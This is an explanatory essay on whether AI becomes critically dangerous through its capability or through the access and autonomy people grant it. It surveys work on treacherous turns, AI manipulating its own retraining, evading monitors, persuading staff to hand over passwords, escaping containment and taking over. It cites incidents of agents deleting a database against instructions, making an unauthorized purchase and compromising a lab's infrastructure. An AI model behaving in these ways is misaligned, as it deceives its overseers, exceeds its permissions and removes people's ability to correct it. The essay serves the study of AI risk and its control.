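# Does AI become critically dangerous through its capability or through the power it is given?

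## The point after which mistakes cannot be corrected

How much harm an AI system could do depends on what it can do and what it has access to. A program that beats every human at chess endangers nobody, while a far cruder one that controls a power grid could black out a city. Researchers who study catastrophic risk are concerned with the critical regime, the conditions under which AI systems could cause an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, if they acted against people. Writers disagree about how AI would enter this regime. Some hold that growing capability, meaning what a system can do when it tries, is enough by itself. Others put more weight on the power people give it, such as accounts, money, machines and permission to act without asking. Still others doubt that anyone can separate the two.

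The critical regime has its own name because trial and error stops working in it. Engineers ordinarily build something, watch it fail and build a better version. When a bridge falls, people survive to inspect the wreckage, but nobody could do the same after a failure that killed or disempowered everyone. Alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, therefore has to succeed in the critical regime without the full-scale failures that engineers usually learn from.

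### Before and After

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguish two periods in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the first, called Before, no AI is powerful enough to kill its makers or to resist their attempts to align it. In the second, called After, a superintelligence (an AI far beyond humans at nearly all intellectual work), or a group of them, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Researchers have to align AI Before, since a misaligned AI would not let them do it later. The alignment then has to hold After, in conditions where nobody has tested it.

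On this view, no safe test can show how an AI will behave once it is able to kill people, because any test that people are sure to survive is a test of an AI that cannot kill them. An AI that understands its situation will recognise this, so it may behave well in the test either because it would never turn on people or because it does not yet expect to succeed. *Irretrievability* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares the test to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A borrower who repays the ten dollars may still steal the billion without having changed at all, because only the larger sum is worth stealing.

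The worry predates today's language models. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a team that raises an AI in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The AI behaves better as it gets smarter, so the team concludes that smarter AI is safer and lets it out. Bostrom calls what follows the treacherous turn, in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak strikes once it is strong. He also describes a variant without early plotting, in which the AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time the only way to do that is to be helpful and earn money, and the AI does so sincerely. Eventually it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably. Someone who had read the AI's every thought during testing would have found no hidden plan, because the AI had not yet formed one.

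Yudkowsky and Soares consider two ways to learn in advance what an AI would do with a real opportunity to seize power. The first is to stage a fake opportunity and see whether the AI takes it. They reply that an AI fooled by the staging is less capable than the one they are worried about, and that being told it has a weapon is different from having built one. The second is to study the AI's internal workings and predict its behavior. They reply that the prediction would rest on a theory of machine cognition that had never been tested on the real case. They also expect an AI's mind to change a good deal on the way to superintelligence, or the AI to build successors whose internals differ from its own. These replies make a good case that no safe test can be conclusive, but they do much less to show that safe tests tell us little, which is the claim people mostly argue about.

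Their definition of Before also contains two thresholds, because an AI might become able to resist correction well before it could kill anybody. Yudkowsky's example of a lost means of correction is the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In November 1982 its engineers sent it a software update to spare its ageing battery. The update overwrote the code that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates. The counterpart in AI would be a system that can interfere with its own retraining. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith describes an AI that could manipulate its training to keep its values unchanged, but could not escape or take over. He calls this a local vulnerability. Unlike Viking's engineers, people could still switch the system off and train another, even though they had lost retraining as a way to correct it.

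### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's earlier *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, gave the problem a lasting name. It warned that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI of dangerous intelligence. Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found the phrase unclear and analyzed it in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024).

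He points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because a drinker who is fatally poisoned cannot learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely, even though the failure would be final. People have also managed hard things on the first attempt, such as the moon landing, by practising on lower-stakes problems that resembled the real one closely enough. The phrase "critical try" is therefore alarming only if one also believes that failure is fairly likely and that lower-stakes work with AI cannot teach enough to make it unlikely, and each of those beliefs needs its own argument.

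Carlsmith then defines the first critical try more precisely, using Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom means a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough for "complete world domination". Carlsmith takes it roughly as the ability to kill or disempower all humans if the AI tries. The first critical try comes when some AI first has this ability, if one ever does. (He treats separately the cases in which many AIs have it only collectively.) Until then, the AI's limits protect people even if it is hostile. Once it has the ability, their safety depends on its motives.

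This definition concerns what would happen if the AI made the attempt, and does not mention intelligence. The outcome depends on everything that would affect the attempt, including the AI's skill, the machines and money at its disposal, who would notice, and who would fight back. The advantage is therefore relative. The EA Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Carlsmith concludes that people can try to prevent the moment from arriving by keeping power widely spread and defences good enough that no single AI could win. In the 2025 essay he adds that before the first superintelligence arrived, somewhat weaker AIs would already have been tightening computer security and probing the systems that monitor their successors. He is fairly hopeful about this unless progress is very fast,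 though relying more on other AIs for defence also increases the danger from those AIs acting together.

Domination is also harder to achieve than destruction. Suppose an AI could wipe out humanity but would then stop working itself because no one was left to run the power stations. It would have no real strategic advantage, yet its failure would be just as final. The critical regime may therefore begin somewhat earlier than a strict reading of Bostrom's term implies.

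Carlsmith notes that people may not know when this point arrives. The definition suggests why, because someone would have to know both how far the AI could get if it tried its hardest and how well the world would hold up. There may also be no sharp moment when it arrives, since a takeover attempt has some probability of success and Carlsmith thinks there might be a succession of AIs with steadily better odds.

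An AI's chance of winning affects its behavior as well as the outcome. An AI that is almost certain to win need not worry about the consequences of losing, and if it has many ways to win, it can choose one that doesn't violate its scruples. An AI with a one-in-ten chance has to weigh both the consequences of losing and its scruples about the available methods. It may behave well for reasons that would no longer apply if its chance were nine in ten. It might also make an early attempt despite the low odds and get caught, which would be bad for the AI but would teach everyone else a lot.

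This kind of uncertainty affects even people who do not rely on an AI's motives. Carlsmith expects near-term arguments for the safety of particular systems to rest heavily on claims that the AI could not do a certain thing even if it tried. Relying on such a claim is a critical try with respect to that claim.

### What earlier failures can teach

Developers can still learn from failures short of catastrophe. For example, they might catch an AI in a failed attempt to take over and study how it came to try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there is a first critical try, but complains that Yudkowsky often goes from there to claiming that nothing can be learned about alignment beforehand. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments. He worries that a company can probably build valuable products without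 solving alignment, so nothing will force it to act on the lessons in time.

Yudkowsky denies making that slide, and *AGI Ruin* does say that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. In *Irretrievability*, he restates his position that this information may not be enough. NASA built the Mars Observer with experience of earlier probes and an excellent grasp of the physics. With that knowledge, the probe flew for 330 days, but it fell silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was a valve that leaked vapour into the fuel lines during eleven months of weightlessness, which a vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced.

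Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, makes a different objection to the division in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He sees no sharp Before and After, because AI has improved continuously and different skills pass the human level at different times. He expects a long series of increasingly large failures, each visible before the next, and thinks that if things end badly it will be because people "had many shots and missed them all". Yudkowsky replied that even if failures grow smoothly from ones people can observe to ones that kill the observers, people still need to generalise from the first kind to the second.

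Both can be right. Small steps are very valuable because they make the last safe test more like the first dangerous case, but the AI's opportunity in the test is still not real. Whether the test's results carry over is a matter of degree, as several researchers said in the discussion under *Irretrievability*. One of them, Sam Marks, thinks each new level of capability brings some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparatory work with weaker AIs can lower it substantially. He found nothing in the essay to change his estimate. Analogies with space probes can show that a gap between the test and the real case may be fatal, but they can't be used to estimate how large the gap is for AI.

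### More capable, or more powerful?

The width of the gap depends on what changes when a system crosses it, and the founding texts don't separate a change in the system's capability from a change in the power it is given. *AGI Ruin* gives a series of examples of AIs at the dangerous level. The first is smart enough to build a nanosystem, a molecular-scale machine, and has explicit authorization to build one. The second is equally able to build one but has no authorization, so it gets onto the internet without permission and pays a human to combine the ingredients. Another breaks out onto the internet and builds something smarter than itself on the computers it can hack. Another needs only a two-way channel to people, authorized or not, because it is smart enough to manipulate them like machinery. Through these examples, people knowingly grant the AI less and less power, and it needs more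 intelligence to make up for that.

Yudkowsky, Barak and Carlsmith differ on whether a system crosses the line by becoming more capable, by receiving more power, or only when both happen. Yudkowsky leans strongly towards capability, writing in the same list that anything substantially smarter than humans is a threat if people even look at its outputs. Barak describes the dangerous state as one in which AI is both very powerful and deeply integrated into infrastructure, and he expects the two to grow together. Under Carlsmith's neutral definition, an AI could gain a decisive advantage because it got smarter, because someone connected it to more systems, or because the defences around it decayed while the AI itself did not change.

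Carlsmith's 2025 essay also describes a situation in which withholding access from AIs would matter. He uses the term global vulnerability condition for a world where humans stay in charge only because AIs choose not to seek power, or because active efforts to restrict their options succeed. The world is already in that condition if strong security is all that prevents a very capable AI from taking over. But while the restrictions hold, human control does not depend entirely on the AI's motives.

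If restrictions of that sort can hold, researchers can keep a highly capable system weak in practice while they look for deception or try out alignment methods, at a stage when a mistake would still do little harm. If enough capability makes up for any access withheld, they lose this chance just as the systems become most worth studying. Carlsmith argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that unless restrictions tighten as capability grows, there are fewer and fewer situations in which it is safe to test an AI at all. For example, an AI that is good enough at manipulation is dangerous to talk to at any length, and one that is good enough at hacking is dangerous to run behind ordinary security.

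Keeping capability and power apart would not close the gap between Before and After, because the restrictions that make the study safe also deny the AI the opportunity it would have in After. The test would still be a low-stakes one. But researchers could test the same AI that will later be given more power, instead of judging a more capable system by how a simpler one behaved. A first success would also help with later leaps to stronger systems with wider options. Carlsmith notes that people would then have evidence that their approach had worked once, and perhaps the help of the AI they had made safe.

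## Capability, affordance, permission and opportunity

A system's capability and its power can change separately. For example, a company might use a language model to help run the servers behind its online shop. At first the model only answers employees' questions in text. Later the company connects it to an email account, and then to the cloud account where the company rents and configures its servers. One weekend, the alarms that monitor the cloud account fail and nobody notices. Nobody has retrained the model, and it is no more capable than when it only answered questions, but it could now do far more damage.

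### What a system could do and what it can do now

Much of the vocabulary for describing these changes comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) uses "available affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities in a system's surroundings through which it can influence the world. Examples include internet access, a robot arm, and a person who reads the system's output and might act on it.

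The paper then divides a system's capabilities according to the affordances it is assumed to have. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could eventually obtain from its present position. A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it has no contextual or reachable capability to do so until somebody loads it. In the paper's example of a reachable capability, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator and use that.

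Suppose tests have shown that the company's model configures servers well when given the tools. While the model is a text-only adviser, configuring servers is one of its absolute capabilities but not one of its contextual ones. Connecting the cloud account makes the capability contextual without changing the skill itself. It is harder to tell whether the capability was already reachable, because the adviser might have persuaded the employee to hand over a login. The company decides what the model can do today, but the model's own skill helps determine what further capabilities it could reach.

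The definition of absolute capability needs a limit on which affordances count. Taken literally, "any hypothetical set" of affordances includes a phone line to a hundred expert engineers, which would let even a weak model get nearly any server repaired. A later Apollo report on loss of control, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), defines capability a little more tightly, as what a system can do when people elicit its best performance and give it sufficient resources. Somebody still has to judge whether a resource lets the system use its own skill, as a code editor does for a model that can program, or makes that skill unnecessary, as a better programmer on call would.

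One also has to decide what counts as part of the system. Sharkey and colleagues include the model's standing instructions and any database it consults. In their example, a model with no skill at cyberattacks may learn that skill by reading documentation for attack software included in its instructions. They treat this as a change in capability, even though the model's parameters stay the same. On this view, a company makes the system more capable by adding its cloud provider's manual to the instructions, but gives it an affordance by adding a login.

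A system's propensity is its tendency to do some of the things it can do rather than others. GPT-3.5 usually refused requests for harmful content, but users who found ways past the refusals showed that it could produce such content. One success in any setting proves a capability, whereas a claim about propensity needs a representative sample of the situations the system will meet. Behavioral tests alone cannot prove that a system lacks a capability.

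Systems with similar capabilities may therefore behave differently. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 400 simulated cases where a model could pursue a harmful aim and try to hide it from a monitor. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro more often completed the harmful aim without the monitor catching it, which the paper counts as a failure. The researchers attribute this to a difference in how well the two models evaded monitoring. They also gave each model a score that multiplies its misaligned motive, its harmful capability and its evasion of monitoring, so a very low value for any of the three pulls the whole score down. Across models, this score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate, but the correlation was only 0.57 when they compared individual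 scenarios. Because the simulations supplied whatever access each scenario required, the result is evidence about motive, skill and evasion, but provides little evidence about the effect of withholding access.

### From capability to effect

Sharkey and colleagues arrange their terms in a causal chain. It starts with human decisions about how to govern AI development, design a training run, secure a system and release it. Computing power and training data go into a learning process, which produces the algorithms inside the network. Those algorithms give the system its absolute capabilities and propensities. Its available affordances then determine which capabilities it can exercise. The system's behavior follows from all of these and affects the world.

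Affordances come late in this chain. Sharkey and colleagues call them "orthogonal" to absolute capability, meaning that either can change without the other. When a model trains on a fixed collection of text, its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal while its contextual ones hardly change, because its outputs affect almost nothing. When the finished model is released, its contextual capabilities may grow a great deal while its absolute ones hardly change. Sharkey and colleagues consider the usual distinction between training and deployment only a rough guide to danger, since a system that learns by talking with real people has affordances before its release.

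Capability and affordances are "orthogonal" in definition, but the same paper predicts that they will rise together in highly capable systems. Thieves are more likely to target such systems, and the systems are better able to copy themselves out of a company's computers. Theft or self-copying could leave a system with affordances that nobody meant to give it.

Some engineering changes a model's capabilities and its affordances at once. A scaffold is software around a model that, for instance, passes its outputs to tools or to other copies of the model. Sharkey and colleagues hold that the scaffold's program changes the model's affordances, while the prompts that guide the model inside it change its capabilities. Developers usually add the program and the prompts together, so an observer cannot tell from an improvement alone which of them was responsible.

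### Access and authorization

The company's model only gives advice in text, so it can affect the outside world only through a person who interprets its words and acts on them. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call this a mediated environment. They rate an agent's efficacy from 0 to 5 by how much control it has over its environment and how consequential that environment is. An agent with comprehensive influence in a mediated environment scores 4, the same as one with intermediate influence in a physical environment. A human go-between lowers the rating by one level, so they don't regard a system as harmless just because people carry out its suggestions.

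The email account lets the model reach people who never chose to consult it, which expands its affordances and, with them, its contextual capabilities. Its permissions determine what it may do with the account. Stix and colleagues define permissions as a system's authorizations to exercise its capabilities through its affordances. They give the example of a system that can open a social media site and read the posts but lacks permission to publish any. Conversely, a system might have permission to publish but be unable to use it until someone provides access to the site.

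Suppose the company allows the model to answer customers but not to promise refunds. It could impose this limit by telling the model not to promise any, or by passing outgoing messages through a filter that blocks such promises. The instruction works only if the model tends to obey it. The filter also works on a disobedient model, unless the model is capable enough to get around it. Stix and colleagues blur this difference by speaking both of what a system is authorized to do and of what its developers enable it to do.

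Stix and colleagues recount two incidents in which AI systems went against their instructions. One system deleted an entire database although it had been told not to modify the code. OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Both systems had the affordance to act but not the permission. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists "technical permissions" beyond what a task requires as a hazard in itself. The phrase suggests a different sense of "permission", in which a system has permission to do whatever the software allows, including, in the first incident, deleting the database.

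Unlike the email account, the cloud account lets the model obtain more affordances. Stix and colleagues note that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a system with cloud access, unlike a customer service chatbot, has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out model weights. So at this step the model's reachable capabilities may grow even more than its contextual ones. The company may permit only routine changes to its servers, but if the model can issue credentials, the limits of the model's access depend partly on which ones it issues.

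The consequences also depend on what the servers do. Stix and colleagues use "deployment context" to mean a system's intended use together with the environment it operates in. They compare a military system that transcribes archived documents with one that helps select targets. Only the targeting system is in what they call a high-stakes context. Similarly, the company's model could have the same cloud permissions at a hospital as at an online shop, but a wrong command at the hospital might interrupt patients' treatment rather than a customer's order.

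### Autonomy as a design decision

Developers who give a model a cloud account must also decide how often it has to consult someone before using it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision because developers can vary it without changing the agent's capabilities or environment. A highly capable agent might have to ask before every action, and a weak one might run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. The paper describes five levels of autonomy, based on the user's role at each level.

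| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plan and calls on the agent for help | The agent acts only on request or after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent does most of the work | The user has ways to give detailed feedback |
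| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions | The agent requests approval under conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity logs | The user has an emergency off switch |

At level 1, the company's employee would decide to move the shop to a cheaper server and ask the model for the commands. At level 4, the model would plan the move itself and ask only before shutting down the old server. The model, the account and the available commands could be the same in both cases.

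Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which in their examples depends largely on an agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. Another agent may have many tools but stop regularly to ask its user for guidance. A company can therefore decide separately how much access to give an agent and how closely to supervise it.

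Their proposed measure of autonomy partly undoes its separation from capability. An evaluator first has the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user steps in and becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches that rate. The user's level of involvement in the final round determines the agent's level of autonomy. But an agent designed to run alone might need help simply because it was bad at the tasks, and the test would then rate it as less autonomous than its design. Huang and colleagues go further and list autonomy, in the sense of sustained action without human intervention, among the harm-enabling capabilities. Being able to work unsupervised for a week is a capability, but the people who deploy a system decide whether it does so.

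The levels also describe an agent's design, not how attentive its users are. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an approver may lose interest and start approving everything, and they ask how a misaligned agent might exploit this to gain more autonomy. An agent that needs only a click on "approve" to earn money may be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

### Opportunity

During the weekend when the alarms are down, the model has the same accounts, permissions and level of autonomy as on Friday, but an unauthorized action is more likely to go through before anyone stops it. The model has more opportunity, meaning that circumstances outside the system make an action possible at a given time. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) draws a similar distinction in explaining how wars between lesser powers might lead to loss of control. Such a war could make people more likely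 to deploy poorly controlled AI, or to give it "risky affordances", in conditions where humans find it difficult or costly to detect and limit the harm. The fighting might weaken supervision of a system without connecting it to anything new.

Sharkey and colleagues include "opportunities" in their definition of an affordance, so they could count the broken alarm as one. Separating opportunities from other affordances is useful because different people can address them. Whoever connected the cloud account can disconnect it, but someone else may be responsible for keeping the alarms working. Opportunities can also change without anyone making a decision, so a review of the model's access on Friday would not have revealed Saturday's danger.

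The evaluation nonprofit METR uses "opportunity" more broadly. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the means, motive and opportunity of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Means are the harmful actions the agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. Opportunity therefore depends on permanent safeguards as well as temporary lapses. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They lacked the means to make one highly robust, but METR expected them to become able to make such deployments considerably more robust within months.

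Huang and colleagues likewise trace their framework to theories that explain crime by motivation, capability and weak control. But their third factor, evasion of monitoring, is a property of the model, whereas METR's third factor is largely a property of the safeguards. An action can go unnoticed because the monitor is poor or because the model is good at hiding it, and an investigator who knows only that it went unnoticed cannot tell which. At the company, the alarm would have had to fail for a less skilful model to go unnoticed, but a more skilful one might have disabled a working alarm.

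### The same words in other frameworks

Writers on AI governance do not all divide the subject this way. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which is meant for organisations that use AI agents and almost reverses the terms. The framework defines capabilities as the actions a system can autonomously execute over the tools and resources it has access to, and it lists internet access and business transactions among them. Affordances, a term taken from Gaver (1991), are the components and design of the system, including the language model itself.

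Connecting the company's model to the cloud account would thus add capabilities as Khoo and colleagues define them, but leave its absolute capabilities, in Sharkey and colleagues' sense, unchanged. Khoo and colleagues chose their definition because many different tools let a system do the same thing, one tool may let it do many things, and people without technical training find it easier to think about actions than about software. Their definition suits an organisation that wants a list of things to guard against, but it is much less useful for asking whether capability or granted power makes AI dangerous, because it already requires both skill and access. Sharkey and colleagues' closest term to Khoo and colleagues' "capability" is "contextual capability".

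The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stays closer to Apollo's usage but says "access" instead of "affordances". It defines access as the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, and lists permissions separately. Because definitions differ, two writers can agree that "capability" is what makes AI dangerous and still recommend different remedies. One may want to stop training stronger models, while the other wants to disconnect existing models from the internet.

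### A password and a computing budget

Suppose the text-only adviser persuades an employee to tell it the password to the cloud account. Its skill at persuasion is a capability, and one that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as relevant to loss of control. The conversation with the employee is an affordance, and the password becomes another once she shares it. If she was unusually tired or nobody had trained her to refuse such requests, the model also had a good opportunity. Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a dangerous system's only contact with the world is a single terminal where researchers talk to it. If it were capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access. Before then, its contextual capabilities would be small but its reachable capabilities would be dangerously large.

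It is less clear whether the company granted this access or the model acquired it. If the employee thought she was writing to the IT department, nobody knowingly gave the model anything, so the access is acquired. If she was entitled to share the password and the model truthfully explained why it needed the password, the access is granted, even though the model asked for it. Many cases would fall in between, such as a true explanation that leaves out something she would have wanted to know. Stix and colleagues warn of future systems manipulating "insufficiently informed" users into granting affordances and permissions. This suggests looking at what the person understood when she agreed. That test leaves some cases unclear, but it shows why a record of formal approvals might overstate how much access people knowingly gave.

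A large computing budget is hard to classify for another reason. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, separate the features that identify a system, such as its architecture and parameters, from the operational context in which it is tested. They take this division from Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. The operational context includes the system's tools, its hardware and its inference budget, which is how much computation it may use while answering. The inference budget is an affordance, since the company can raise or cut it without altering the model. If the model solves a harder problem with a larger budget, it already had the capability as Stix and colleagues define it, which is what a system can do with sufficient resources. But "sufficient" has no obvious upper limit,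 so an evaluator who tests a model on a small budget may underestimate what it could do with a larger one.

Sharkey and colleagues treat the computing power used in training as one of the main inputs to a system's absolute capabilities, so the same chips can provide an affordance when they run a model and raise its capability when they train it. A system that controls its own computing budget could switch between these uses. The company's model might use the rented servers to run more copies of itself, which would give it more resources without making any copy more skilled. If it used them to train an improved copy, the access the company had granted would have produced a more capable system.

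## Three ways capability and access could combine

Most people who argue over whether capability or granted power makes AI dangerous accept that both matter, but they disagree about how the two combine. A toy model can illustrate where they disagree. Its numbers are arbitrary, and nobody has measured the quantities they stand for.

Let *c* be a system's capability, *a*₀ the access people have granted it, and *a* its current access, whether granted or acquired. Let *s* be the strength of the security that keeps it from gaining more access, and *d* the strength of the world's defences against what it might do. The system is critical when *c* × *a* reaches *d*, so a system with twice the capability needs only half the access.

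The system may also use the access it has to get more. Each step multiplies *a* by *c*/*s*. When capability exceeds security, access grows, and each gain is larger than the last. When security exceeds capability, the system can keep only the access people gave it, so *a* never falls below *a*₀. The table shows what happens to four systems if *s* is 40 and *d* is 100.

| System | *c* | *a*₀ | *c* × *a* at the start | What happens next |
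|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 30 | 1 | 30 | Stays at 30 and never becomes critical |
| Administrator | 30 | 4 | 120 | Is critical at once |
| Strong adviser | 50 | 1 | 50 | Rises to 62.5, 78.1, 97.7 and 122.1, so it is critical on the fourth step |
| Sealed system | Any | 0 | 0 | Stays at 0 |

The adviser and the administrator are equally capable and differ only in the access people granted them. The strong adviser starts with as little access as the ordinary adviser, and nobody gives it more. But its capability is 1.25 times the strength of the security, so its access grows by a quarter at every step. The sealed system is safe however capable it is, because it has no access to multiply.

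As long as *c* is no greater than *s*, a system is critical only if people grant it access of at least *d*/*c*. That is about 3.3 for a system with a capability of 30, and less for a more capable one, so the boundary depends on both factors. Once *c* exceeds *s*, any amount of access is eventually enough, and granting less only delays the point at which the system becomes critical. With a hundredth of its original access, the strong adviser would need 24 steps instead of four. Doubling the world's defences would delay it only until the seventh step. Raising *s* to 50 would stop it, at least until someone built a more capable system.

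Two people could therefore accept the same equations and still disagree about whether capability or access is decisive, because they disagree about how high *s* is and whether anyone can raise it. Yudkowsky warns that anything substantially smarter than humans is a threat if people even look at its outputs, which amounts to claiming that *s* is low and will stay low. Someone who trusts containment more thinks *s* is already high, or that security can improve as fast as AI does.

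Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 give some evidence about raising *s*. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it found preliminary signs that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack skills, and moved work on that model into more secure environments. OpenAI could still raise *s* after agents had acquired access that nobody meant to give them. But it tightened its infrastructure only after a breach, which would be too late if the breach were irreversible. The restrictions also redirected research more than they reduced it. Computing power for Astra-class work fell by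 59% in the week after the August restrictions, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of that loss.

### What the toy model leaves out

The threshold at *s* is much too sharp. With one unit of access, a system with a capability of 39 stays safe forever, while one with a capability of 41 becomes critical on the 37th step. Real security has many barriers that require different skills, and AI systems are not equally good at all of them. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) describes AIs that, as of April 2026, could often finish easily checked tasks that would take the best human experts months, but had made much less progress on work that was conceptually tricky or hard to verify. A system like that might break into computers easily but be poor at planning what to do with them. Its *c* for gaining access may therefore differ from its *c* for using that access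 to cause a catastrophe.

In the toy model, nobody notices the system's attempts to gain access, and every attempt succeeds as long as *c* exceeds *s*. If each step instead carried a one-in-five chance that someone would notice and shut the system down, the strong adviser would complete its four steps about 41% of the time. If it started with a hundredth of the access and needed 24 steps, it would succeed only about once in 200 attempts. So withholding access could help a great deal even when *c* exceeds *s*, because more steps give people more chances to intervene. It would help less if the more capable system were also better at hiding, because the chance of detection would then fall when people most needed it.

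A system might also be able to gain more power but choose not to, because the odds are poor, it has scruples, or it is content as it is. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith compares it to an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, but would have to give up a job she may like for a life on the run. The toy model omits all such reasons. That is reasonable for deciding when a system becomes critical, but reading the result as a forecast of what AIs will do would be a serious mistake.

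The toy model also contains only one AI. Ten advisers, each at 30, could not reach 100 separately but might do so together. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith distinguishes AIs that could take over by coordinating from AIs that would disempower people just by all seeking power in the same period. A war, for example, might tempt many AIs to seek power at once without any communication between them. If people relied on other AIs for defence, part of *d* could also change sides, which would strengthen the attackers and weaken the defences. Carlsmith thinks this kind of collective advantage is harder to prevent than a decisive advantage for one AI.

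The sealed system is safe only because it is useless. With no access, it has no output channel, so nobody can read what it produces. Anyone who wants to benefit from a system, or even to test it, has to make *a*₀ greater than zero. The toy model assumes that the smallest useful amount of access would compound, but this is disputed.

### Power given and power seized

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith places takeover scenarios on a spectrum according to how the AIs got their power. He says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. The spectrum runs from scenarios where AIs seized nearly all their power by going rogue to scenarios where people had given them nearly all of it beforehand.

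At one extreme, a laboratory holds an AI in a high-security environment and uses it only for safety tests, but it escapes and takes over. At the other, people have voluntarily handed over almost every important function of civilization. AIs run the companies, governments, courts and armies, and may have legal rights. Then they begin to go rogue, and people cannot stop them. Carlsmith considers control lost when rogue AIs end up dominant, not when people hand over power, because people chose to do that.

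The toy model can reproduce both ends of this spectrum. When the administrator is critical, people have granted it all the access it has. When the strong adviser becomes critical, people originally granted about 41% of its access. If it had started with a hundredth as much, the granted share would be about 0.5%. Along most of the spectrum, the system needed the access it was granted to seize the rest, so it makes little sense to ask whether capability or granted power was responsible.

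Carlsmith also describes an effect that the toy model misses. Granted power makes rogue behavior more effective. His first example is that AIs can more easily sabotage a laboratory's computer security if they already do most of the security work. Giving an AI that job increases its access and also makes the barrier against further access depend on the AI. Suppose a company put the ordinary adviser, with its capability of 30, in charge of security, and this lowered *s* from 40 to 25. Even if its access were still only 1, it would now gain a fifth more at each step and become critical on the seventh. This one grant of access would let a system that had been too weak to seize power do so. The kind of access people grant may therefore matter more than the amount.

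### Access a system could still obtain

The strong adviser is dangerous before *c* × *a* reaches 100. Stix and colleagues call this a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable AI has enough access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it, or could get that access independently. In the toy model, this state begins as soon as the strong adviser starts running, because no barrier is strong enough to stop it from gaining access. An auditor who checked only what the system could do with its current access would find 50 and conclude that it was safe. The critical regime arguably begins at the same moment, since a system that acted against people would start by acquiring the access it lacked. It would no longer need more access once *c* × *a* reached *d*.

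In another respect, the state of vulnerability is broader than the critical regime. Stix and colleagues call a loss of control "bounded" if it does great damage but people can still contain it, perhaps at enormous cost. Only the "strict" kind, such as human extinction, is permanent. A world could therefore be vulnerable in their sense even if people could still learn from its worst likely failure.

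Stix and colleagues describe two ways an advanced system could gain wide access. In the first, people give it that access in a high-stakes setting because they misjudge the danger, accept it for the sake of what the system can do, or feel they must keep up with competitors. In the second, the system gets around its limits itself, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to reach resources that nobody meant it to have. They recommend restricting access but expect this to work mainly in the near future. They think economic and strategic pressure will later weaken the restrictions, and more capable systems may find a way past them.

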